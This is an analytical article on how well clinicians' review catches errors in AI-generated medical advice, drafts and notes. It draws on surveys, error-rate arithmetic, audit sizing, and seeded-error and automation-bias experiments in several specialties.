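Polls like these cover AI in general. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) surveyed health workers who had been using one system on real patients. The researchers also had specialists check the system's advice.

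The system, AIFYA, is a tablet program based on the language model GPT-4 and Kenya's national protocols for newborn care. A health worker enters details such as vital signs and gestational age, and the program returns a checklist of recommendations, each linked to the relevant protocol page. The worker must acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation before continuing, so this is human-in-the-loop review in the strict sense. Hospitals in Bungoma County, in western Kenya, used AIFYA from September 2024 to June 2025. Fifty health workers completed two days of training and passed a test with a score of at least 80%.

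Thirty-three of the 50 participants answered a survey at the end of the study. Eleven called human oversight of AI-assisted recommendations extremely important and 15 called it very important, for a total of 79%. Five called it moderately important, and two called it slightly important or not important. Seventeen said their main concern was over-dependence on the technology, and 10 said it was inaccurate recommendations. None had used AI or decision-support software before the study.

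The 79% is an importance rating from a small group, and the 17 trained workers who did not answer could have changed it substantially. The study's specialist review is more valuable. Two neonatologists (doctors who specialise in newborns) independently rated 118 of AIFYA's recommendations, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 88 correct, 18 partially correct (safe but incomplete or not ideal) and 12, or 10%, incorrect (potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines). The researchers selected cases to cover common conditions and both routine and complex dosing, so the error rate in everyday use may differ.

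The neonatologists also checked the 118 citations and found only five wrong, so at least seven of the 12 incorrect recommendations must have come with a citation they accepted. A health worker who only checked that the link led to a genuine protocol page could easily have been reassured.

AIFYA automatically logged every override, so Kuria and colleagues had a record of what the health workers changed as well as a list of recommendations that were wrong. They could have matched the two to count how many of the 12 errors the workers rejected or corrected, but they did not. The paper contains no override counts, and Kuria and colleagues note that they assessed the AI's recommendations, not the final clinical decisions. A catch rate based on 12 errors would have been very imprecise, but still useful as a first estimate.

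The paper gives the number of newborns as 550 in some places and 532 in others, and the number of hospitals as two, three or four. These inconsistencies don't affect the survey result, but anyone calculating a catch rate from the logs would have to resolve them first.

Studies in this field often lack override data. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covered 11 studies of tools in clinical use, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

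### Academic surveys

Academic surveys that ask people to score how well human review works seem to be rare. Most ask what people want instead. In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study with 18 radiologists, 15 stressed human control and oversight, and several warned against sending AI results straight to patients or other doctors. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) surveyed 275 Australians for *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*. The respondents were younger and better educated than the general population. They agreed by 88.0% that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-written summaries of their consultations before sharing them, and 90.9% agreed that "clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated outputs."

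*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes closer to rating review itself. In its experiment, 20 experienced primary care physicians checked case notes and draft messages to patients without knowing whether an AI system or another clinician had carried out the consultation. They could edit the text before deciding whether to send the message. They also rated their own edits on a scale from "definitely not clinically significant" to "definitely clinically significant", and described their experience of each review. The edit ratings are more informative about review than a general opinion because they refer to particular changes in particular cases. But physicians could rate only the edits they made, so the ratings don't cover errors they missed.

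The table sorts the main results by the kind of question behind them.

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carta Healthcare, August 2026 | CHIME members, number not given | 77% saw better outcomes with clinicians than with AI alone | Reported outcome |
| Carta Healthcare, August 2026 | The same | 81% call clinician involvement in design and deployment mostly or vitally important | Importance |
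| Carta Healthcare, November 2025 | Health system leaders, possibly eight | 75% call clinician involvement critically important | Importance |
| Carta Healthcare, March 2026 | US healthcare professionals, number not given | 97% want AI to support expertise, not replace it | Preference |
| Sermo | 116 US clinicians | 53% choose mandatory physician review as top safeguard | Preference |
| Wolters Kluwer | Clinicians and patients | About 90% call expert validation very or somewhat important | Importance |
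| Wolters Kluwer | Clinicians | 73% confident they can judge an AI answer unaided | Perceived effectiveness |
| AuntMinnie, on the AMA survey | 1,692 US physicians | 46% would never or rarely want patients to interpret radiology results with AI | Preference |
| Kuria and colleagues | 33 Kenyan health workers | 79% call oversight extremely or very important | Importance |
| Zhou and colleagues | 275 Australian consumers | 88% more comfortable if a doctor reviews AI summaries | Preference |

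Only two of these ten results are effectiveness ratings. One comes from executives who don't review AI output as part of their job, and the other from clinicians who judged their own ability.

### What the ratings are good for

The surveys are fairly good evidence that people trust AI in healthcare more, and are more willing to accept it, when a clinician is involved, because the findings are similar across different questions, countries and sponsors. A hospital that wants staff and patients to accept a new tool has good reason to include human review and tell people about it.

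Surveys show less about how much people would give up for human review, because respondents can agree that it is important without giving anything up. Ratings also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study in which Portuguese physicians rated an AI assistant on five-point scales, lists this ceiling effect among its limitations. It also notes that physicians' satisfaction is not evidence that the answers were clinically correct.

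A choice experiment avoids the problem by making people trade one feature for another. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between medical visits that differed in several ways, including whether a clinician was involved and how well the AI performed. A clinician's involvement raised the probability that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points on average. AI that performed as well as a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of a clinician's involvement. AI that performed better than a specialist had a larger effect, raising it by 32.5 points.

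Although 99% of the clinicians Sermo surveyed wanted physicians to have the final say, 58% would let some AI recommendations go directly to patients without physician review. This includes 49% who would allow it only in low-risk or very specific circumstances and 9% who would allow it in most situations. The other 42% said review should always be required.

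## What do the ratings leave unmeasured?

Effectiveness ratings do not measure the residual error rate (the share of outputs still wrong after review), which is the number that matters most to patients.

### Calculating the residual error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the harmful override rate. An output can be wrong after review for two reasons. Either the AI made a mistake and the reviewer missed it, which happens in a share e(1 − c) of all outputs, or the AI was right and the reviewer made the output wrong, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. The residual error rate r is the sum of the two:

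r = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

For the invented 1,000 drafts, with an error rate of 5%, a catch rate of 60% and a harmful override rate of 2%, the formula and a draft-by-draft count both give an error rate after review of 3.9%.

Suppose instead that reviewers catch only a third of the errors and spoil 1% of the correct outputs. The catch rate is close to what one small experiment found, and the 1% is a guess. The table applies both rates to 10,000 outputs from each of two systems, one that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 1% of the time.

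| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Caught | Missed | Spoiled by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 167 | 333 | 95 | 428 (about 4.3%) |
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 67 | 99 | 166 (about 1.7%) |

Review lowers the first system's error rate from 5% to about 4.3%. Equally careful reviewers raise the second system's error rate from 1% to about 1.7%, because they have far fewer errors to catch and a slightly larger number of correct outputs to change by mistake.

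Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This requires ec to be greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. If c is a third and f is 1%, review helps only when the AI's error rate is above about 2.9%. A software update that cut the error rate from 5% to 1% could therefore make review counterproductive, even if the reviewers worked exactly as before.

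The result depends heavily on the harmful override rate. If the reviewers made only 0.1% of correct outputs wrong, they would lower the second system's error rate from 1% to about 0.8%. A hospital that knew its catch rate but not its harmful override rate could not tell whether review was helping.

The formula also counts every error equally. A physician who corrects one dangerous dose but introduces two wrong phone numbers has increased the number of errors but probably protected the patient, so it makes sense to calculate the rate separately for serious errors. The three inputs can also affect one another. If reviewers check a more accurate system less carefully, the catch rate falls along with the error rate.

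### Better than the AI, or better than the clinician?

The residual error rate can be compared with the error rate of the AI without review or of a clinician working without AI. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose clinicians working alone get 3% of cases wrong. With the first system in the table, reviewed AI gets 4.3% wrong, which is better than the AI alone but worse than the clinicians alone. With the second system, reviewed AI gets 1.7% wrong, which is worse than the AI alone but better than the clinicians alone.

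In Carta Healthcare's CHIME survey, 77% of executives reported better outcomes with clinicians involved than with AI on its own. That comparison helps a hospital decide whether to keep reviewing a tool's output. It doesn't show whether patients were better off than when clinicians worked without AI, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy a tool.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* compares how three inexperienced residents diagnosed fractures, first without AI and then with it. Their share of correct diagnoses rose from 87.5% to 90.1%, and the average number of fractures they missed fell from 129 to 100. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%.

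The last two figures are shares of all patients, and they measure how the AI changed the doctors' diagnoses. Neither is a catch rate or a harmful override rate. A catch rate would measure how often the residents rejected the AI's advice in only the cases it got wrong.

### Why a reviewer can't rate her own catch rate

Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, and catches a third of the errors. She remembers the 17 drafts she corrected. She sent the other 33 because she thought they were fine, so as far as she knows, there were only 17 errors and she caught them all.

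A reviewer who catches 17 errors doesn't know her catch rate, because she doesn't know how many errors the AI made. Her experience would be much the same whether the AI made 17 errors and she caught them all, or it made 170 and she caught one in ten.

Her harmful overrides make her impression even less reliable. If she also spoiled nine or ten correct drafts, she presumably thought she was fixing each one, so she would remember 26 or 27 corrections, more than a third of which made the message worse.

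She sometimes learns of a mistake when a pharmacist calls or the patient writes back. But many patients recover despite a wrong answer, and others go to a different doctor who never sees the message. Hospitals also have trouble tracing problems to AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes a reporting system in which staff can flag a safety problem with AI. He calls it "a weak solution" because staff may attribute an AI problem to something else.

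Surveying more reviewers doesn't help much. Averaging 500 answers evens out the differences between optimists and pessimists, but none of the 500 people knows how many AI errors they miss. Their ratings could also be too low. A physician who has read a lot about AI errors might assume she misses most of them when she actually catches nearly all.

### The Biro experiment

To compare catches with ratings, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Biro and colleagues did this in the simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, with 20 primary care physicians and 18 patient messages. The physicians came from 13 clinics of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project. They read each message with its AI draft, edited the draft if they wanted to and "sent" the reply.

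Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four faulty drafts:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

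More physicians missed each error (65% to 75%) than sent the draft unedited, so some edited a faulty draft but left the error in. Based on the ranges, between four and eight of the 20 did this for each draft. A hospital that counted edits would have recorded these physicians as active reviewers.

The researchers then asked the same 20 physicians about the drafts. Nineteen called them helpful, 18 trustworthy, 15 safe to use and 14 accurate, and 16 said they reduced cognitive workload. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient a message containing an error.

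Some of these ratings may be fair, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded error and a physician can find a draft helpful even if it needs correcting. The safety rating is harder to defend, because a draft that misses an emergency is safe only if the physician notices the omission. However, the physicians were rating the drafts, and they weren't asked how well they had reviewed them.

In March 2026 Ratwani, one of the study's authors, gave a higher figure than two-thirds, telling an audience that when an AI-drafted message contains an error, "75% of the physicians miss catching that error". He was most likely quoting the miss rate for the most frequently missed of the four errors, and two-thirds would then be the average for all four. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately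 with each error, and 15 out of 20 is 75%. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians flagged the child's ketoacidosis, which also leaves 15 who missed it.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 15 physicians missed one error and at least 13 missed each of the others, the average miss rate must be at least 67.5%, but PcMED Project reports 66.6%. Rounding or a few missing answers could explain the difference, which is too small to matter.

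The catch rate of about a third is a rough estimate, because it comes from 20 people and four errors, and different errors could have changed it a lot. The patients were invented, so the physicians didn't know them and couldn't harm them, and may have read less carefully than at work. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, which is probably more than in a real inbox and might have made the physicians read more carefully.

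The experiment shows that physicians can rate AI drafts as safe while missing most of the errors in them, but not whether this is common. At a hospital with a better system or more time for review, physicians might well give high ratings and also catch most of the errors.

### How well physicians assess themselves

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared physicians' opinions of their own skills with outside measurements. The studies were done long before hospitals had language models. Thirteen of their 20 comparisons showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, in which physicians who rated themselves higher did worse. The other seven showed a positive relationship.

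In one study, 62 residents rated their ability to appraise research and then took a test. The correlation between their ratings and scores was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. Fifty Australian general practitioners rated how well they could explain terms from evidence-based medicine, but they rarely explained them as well as their ratings implied. However, another study found that physicians who rated their language and cultural skills highly had more satisfied patients.

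In one of the studies with a positive result, physicians who considered themselves sensitive to patients' emotional problems diagnosed more of them. But those who thought they were better at detecting hidden emotions were less accurate than their colleagues. The second finding is particularly relevant to error checking because a physician who overlooks a hidden emotion, like one who misses an AI error, usually gets no sign of having done so.

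Davis and colleagues also found that, in several studies, the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately. If the same applies to reviewing AI, a hospital can't identify its weak reviewers by asking who feels unsure. But Davis and colleagues considered the studies' quality suboptimal, many participants were trainees, and none of the studies involved AI.

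More recent work suggests that physicians can learn to judge themselves better. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians* reviewed nine studies in which physicians watched recordings of themselves, of an expert or of both. Five studies found that self-assessment was inaccurate at the start, and five found a statistically significant improvement afterwards. Video lets physicians see what they overlooked, which is evidence that people reviewing AI output normally lack.

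The wording of the question may also matter. *Application of the skills network approach to measure physician competence* studied shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. It found encouraging evidence that self-ratings of specific behaviours, such as presenting the options, can help measure competence, although the analysis is more complex than averaging overall ratings. A survey could similarly ask reviewers whether they opened the medication list before sending each of their last ten drafts. Their answers would describe how they review, which they can know, but wouldn't give a catch rate.

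### Perceived and measured time savings

Record systems can log how long clinicians spend on each message, which offers another way to test ratings. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In one, Garcia and colleagues gave 162 clinicians access to the drafts. The clinicians took as long as before to read messages and write replies, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly.

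The San Diego study found that access to drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. In a third study, by Yan and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed the tool could reduce their cognitive load, and 41% believed it could reduce their inbox time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

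NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds per message, but that the mental effort of reviewing them may offset the saving. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff could spend effort reading drafts they had no use for.

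The Dartmouth study that Shryock describes covered 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their physicians, and found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) explains that the researchers used a tool that compares AI replies with real ones. This comparison may overstate the editing, because a draft can differ a lot from what the physician would have written and still be good enough to send.

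Clinicians who report less burden without saving time may be right, because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes just as long. Clinicians know best how tired they feel, but they are less reliable at estimating how many seconds they saved, and they have hardly any basis for judging errors they never noticed.

### Overrides and edits

Hospitals that want more than opinions can often find override and edit rates in their existing logs, but reviewers with the same override rate can catch very different shares of the AI's errors.

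The first system in the table, with an error rate of 5%, would produce 262 overrides in 10,000 outputs, of which 167 correct errors and 95 spoil correct outputs. Another system might be wrong only 2% of the time, with reviewers who catch 82% of its errors and also spoil 1% of its correct outputs. It would have 262 overrides too, but 164 would correct errors and 98 would spoil correct outputs. Both systems would have an override rate of 2.6%, although after review 4.3% of the first system's outputs would be wrong, compared with 1.3% of the other's. Real logs are even harder to interpret because they also include overrides that don't affect whether the output is right.

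Edit rates also don't show how carefully physicians reviewed the notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot of an AI scribe at UC Davis Health in California. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed 1.9% may have been careless or may have liked the scribe's style.

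In a separate sample of notes from the same pilot, physicians found nothing wrong with 68%. If the two samples are roughly comparable, physicians edited many notes they would have considered error-free, so much of the editing was probably for style or personal preference.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking edit rates over time to notice changes in how carefully physicians review. This is reasonable, since a sudden rise in unedited notes would be worth investigating. The rise could mean that physicians had stopped reading closely or that the software had improved.

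### When physicians assess their own AI notes

UC Davis also asked each of the 31 physicians in its pilot to complete 20 assessments of errors in their AI-written notes. The median physician completed 11, and together they assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes, or 4.7%.

The physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of these notes, invented information in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note, for example, included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the physician's plan.

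These numbers are useful, especially for deciding what reviewers should look for. But the 5.3% includes only errors that the physicians noticed, so the AI's true error rate may be higher. They were assessing their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could easily miss an omission if they had forgotten the same detail. The physicians were also volunteers who had adopted the technology early, and Taylor and colleagues warn that differences in how many notes each physician assessed could have biased the results.

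*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another pilot in which clinicians rated their own notes. They gave 86.6% of 494 notes one of the top two accuracy scores and reported that 21.1% needed no editing. The paper presents these results as a safety analysis, but a clinician who overlooks an invented symptom will rate the note as accurate.

Voluntary feedback covers even fewer notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians at a large US hospital system submitted through the scribe app. The 470 physicians used the app for 50,123 patient encounters and commented on 467, or 0.93%. Only 55 physicians submitted comments, and one wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

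The comments do point to real problems. After Dai and colleagues removed comments unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the rest concerned medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a lot, so that figure is weak evidence that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

Dai and colleagues note that physicians may have safety concerns even when they leave no comments, since they may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians also won't report errors they don't notice. A corrected error, a missed error and a perfect note can therefore all look the same in the feedback data.

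### How large an audit has to be

To measure a catch rate directly, a hospital could take a sample of AI outputs, establish independently which were wrong and check what the reviewers did with them. The size of the sample depends on how precise the result has to be. For a margin of error of d either way at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of wrong outputs needed is:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

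The hospital doesn't know c in advance, so it is safest to assume 50%, the value that requires the most errors. For a margin of ten percentage points, the formula then gives about 96 errors. To find that many, the hospital has to check about 1,900 outputs if 5% are wrong, or about 9,600 if 1% are wrong.

With a margin of ten points either way, an audit that found a catch rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%. Halving the margin to five points would take about 384 errors, or nearly 7,700 outputs at a 5% error rate. The hospital would need even more if a few physicians reviewed most of the outputs, because results from the same physician tend to be similar. With about 1,800 correct outputs, the hospital could also estimate a harmful override rate of around 1% to within half a point.

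By comparison, the physicians at UC Davis assessed 356 notes and found serious errors in 19. Even if they missed none, 19 notes are far too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

Establishing which outputs are wrong is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had an AI model search the resulting 565 notes for errors. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute the suspected errors that had passed a filter for importance. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. When the researchers re-reviewed part of the material with different AI reviewers and instructions, the share ranged from 28% to 97%.

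An audit's catch rate also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. If every missing detail counts, physicians will seem to miss a great many errors, including some that they saw and reasonably ignored. The catch rate may look much better if the auditor counts only dangerous errors. Two hospitals can compare their catch rates only if they define an error the same way.

Using a second AI system to check thousands of notes could save a lot of work, but such systems are poor at noticing what is missing. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI judges would score notes with a known error below otherwise identical notes without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered information and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. When the AI first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for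 each one in the note, it still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

Notes written by clinicians also can't simply be used as the standard for accuracy. The researchers compared 98 of them, from two public collections, with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Seeded errors are known in advance, and about 96 of them would give the same ten-point margin of error as checking 1,900 ordinary outputs. However, physicians may find seeded errors easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

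## How often do clinicians accept wrong AI advice in experiments?

In seeded-error experiments since 2023, the share of wrong AI recommendations that clinicians accepted ranged from about one in six to about four in five. An average of these figures would mean little, because the experiments covered different specialties and kinds of mistake, and some mistakes were much easier to see than others.

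### Wrong advice to AI-trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of invented patients).

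The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group could consult error-free diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The other group's recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could also use conventional reference sources. The physicians could choose whether to look at the AI's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

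Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with seeded errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

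The gap was wider for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, at 90.5% against 76.1%, or 18.3 points after adjustment. These percentages include partial credit. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by MedPath, a physician earned 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for an incorrect one, so someone who named a reasonable alternative every time would have scored 50%.

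The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on a faulty case was about 28 points. If they also affected only the 70% of physicians who consulted the AI, those physicians lost about 40 points per faulty case. Both estimates are rough, because a physician who spotted one error may then have distrusted sound advice too. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if wrong advice ruined some answers and left others untouched.

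The 14-point difference measures the harm of wrong AI advice compared with right advice. Both groups had AI, and the trial had no group that worked without it, so it can't show whether the physicians given three faulty recommendations did better or worse than they would have on their own. For example, if they would have averaged 65% without AI, they still did better with it, but if they would have averaged 80%, the faulty advice lowered their scores.

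It also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped because, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken the course. The training didn't prevent the damage, but untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 25.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44 physicians. Losing six people could shift the averages in a trial this small, though probably not by enough to remove a gap of this size.

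### Mammograms and experience

An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring a catch rate, because it reports how often readers were right when the advice was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's advice.

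The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that readers would come to trust the system. Of the 40 that followed, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows, in effect, how often readers caught the AI's errors. The very experienced readers, who had more than 15 years of experience on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, still failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. Some of their wrong answers may have matched neither the AI's category nor the answer key's, so the share who adopted the AI's exact category could be lower.

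The middle column shows that readers who saw a correct suggestion gave a different, wrong category in about 20% of cases, which is the harmful override rate. Weighting the two columns by the test's mix of correct and wrong suggestions gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group did as well as a reader who copied all 40 suggestions without looking at the images, who would have scored 70%.

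This comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart and a one-category difference doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Ratings that are too high tend to lead to unnecessary tests, while low ones can delay a cancer diagnosis.

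Like the Pakistani trial, the experiment included no readings without AI. The radiologists might have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own. In that case, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points, to 80%, and the wrong ones lowered it by 40 points, to 20%, rather than by the full 60.

### Biased models and explanations

An experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, included a baseline in which clinicians worked without AI. The participants were clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary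 disease.

Each clinician saw nine vignettes with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the first two had no AI input, the next six had an AI prediction, and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague. Clinicians were right 73% of the time on the first two vignettes.

A standard AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, Healthcare Dive reports. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. If these effects held in general, clinicians would be more accurate with AI than without it as long as fewer than about one case in five came with advice as bad as the biased model's.

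Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. Explanations are a popular remedy for unseen errors. The US exemption for decision-support software, for example, depends on the clinician being able to review the basis for each recommendation. In this experiment, the explanations should have revealed which models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who saw that a model had relied on bone to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to ignore the diagnosis.

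The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of lost accuracy, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the standard model, accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline when clinicians saw an explanation and 2.9 points above it when they didn't. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on highlighted images to expose a bad model. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of explanation, such as a link to a drug reference or a sentence the clinician can check against the chart.

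The researchers suggested that limited knowledge of AI might be one reason clinicians failed to catch the biased advice. That may be part of it, but the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

In these three experiments the AI gave wrong advice, but readers can also make errors when it flags nothing. A small British study measured these omission errors against an unaided baseline. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast-screening programme interpreted 60 exams with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises the results.

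For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. A log of overrides wouldn't show this drop, because there was no mark to override.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set contained far more AI mistakes than normal screening does. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies this result and those of the Dratsch and Qazi experiments as signals, its term for findings that rest on a single study or a weak design.

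### Where clinicians resisted

Intensive care doctors in London did much better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The study used a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the bedside nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers also asked whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

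Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% doesn't count them, so 83% is the fairer comparison.

Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch. The researchers counted a recommendation as unsafe only if it was an extreme overdose or underdose, and they acknowledge this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors had already written down their own dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out. They also knew that nobody had yet evaluated the system prospectively, on new patients. They were under no time pressure, and the question about stopping the AI prompted them to consider whether it was dangerous.

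The 29% rate of stopping safe recommendations would matter more in practice than it seems to here. If an AI system made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, doctors would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones at the same rates. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't necessarily harmful, because the best doses in sepsis are unknown and the doctor's alternative may be just as good. But a hospital would get little use from a system whose recommendations its doctors stopped that often.

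Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice pulled each doctor's own dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

A doctor who planned 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 ml and settled on 200 ml would score 0.25. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, though a sample of 38 doctors is too small to show that both had equal influence. Doctors may still reject a dangerous recommendation but move their dose towards it, and a count of stopped recommendations would not include this effect.

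Eye tracking, which covered half of the doctors, also gave mixed results. These doctors fixated on unsafe recommendations 37% more often than on safe ones, but did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after an unsafe one. They seem to have recognised the bad doses from what they already knew about the patient. The nurse followed a script to try to talk the doctors out of their decisions, but succeeded only 5% of the time.

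AI advice also had little effect on dermatologists' accuracy, whether it was correct or incorrect. In Küper and colleagues' 2025 experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists each made 24 classifications, first unaided and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3% and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. Overall, accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, though the paper gives the average gain as 1%, presumably because of rounding. Dermatologists with less than five years' experience did not gain significantly more or less than the others.

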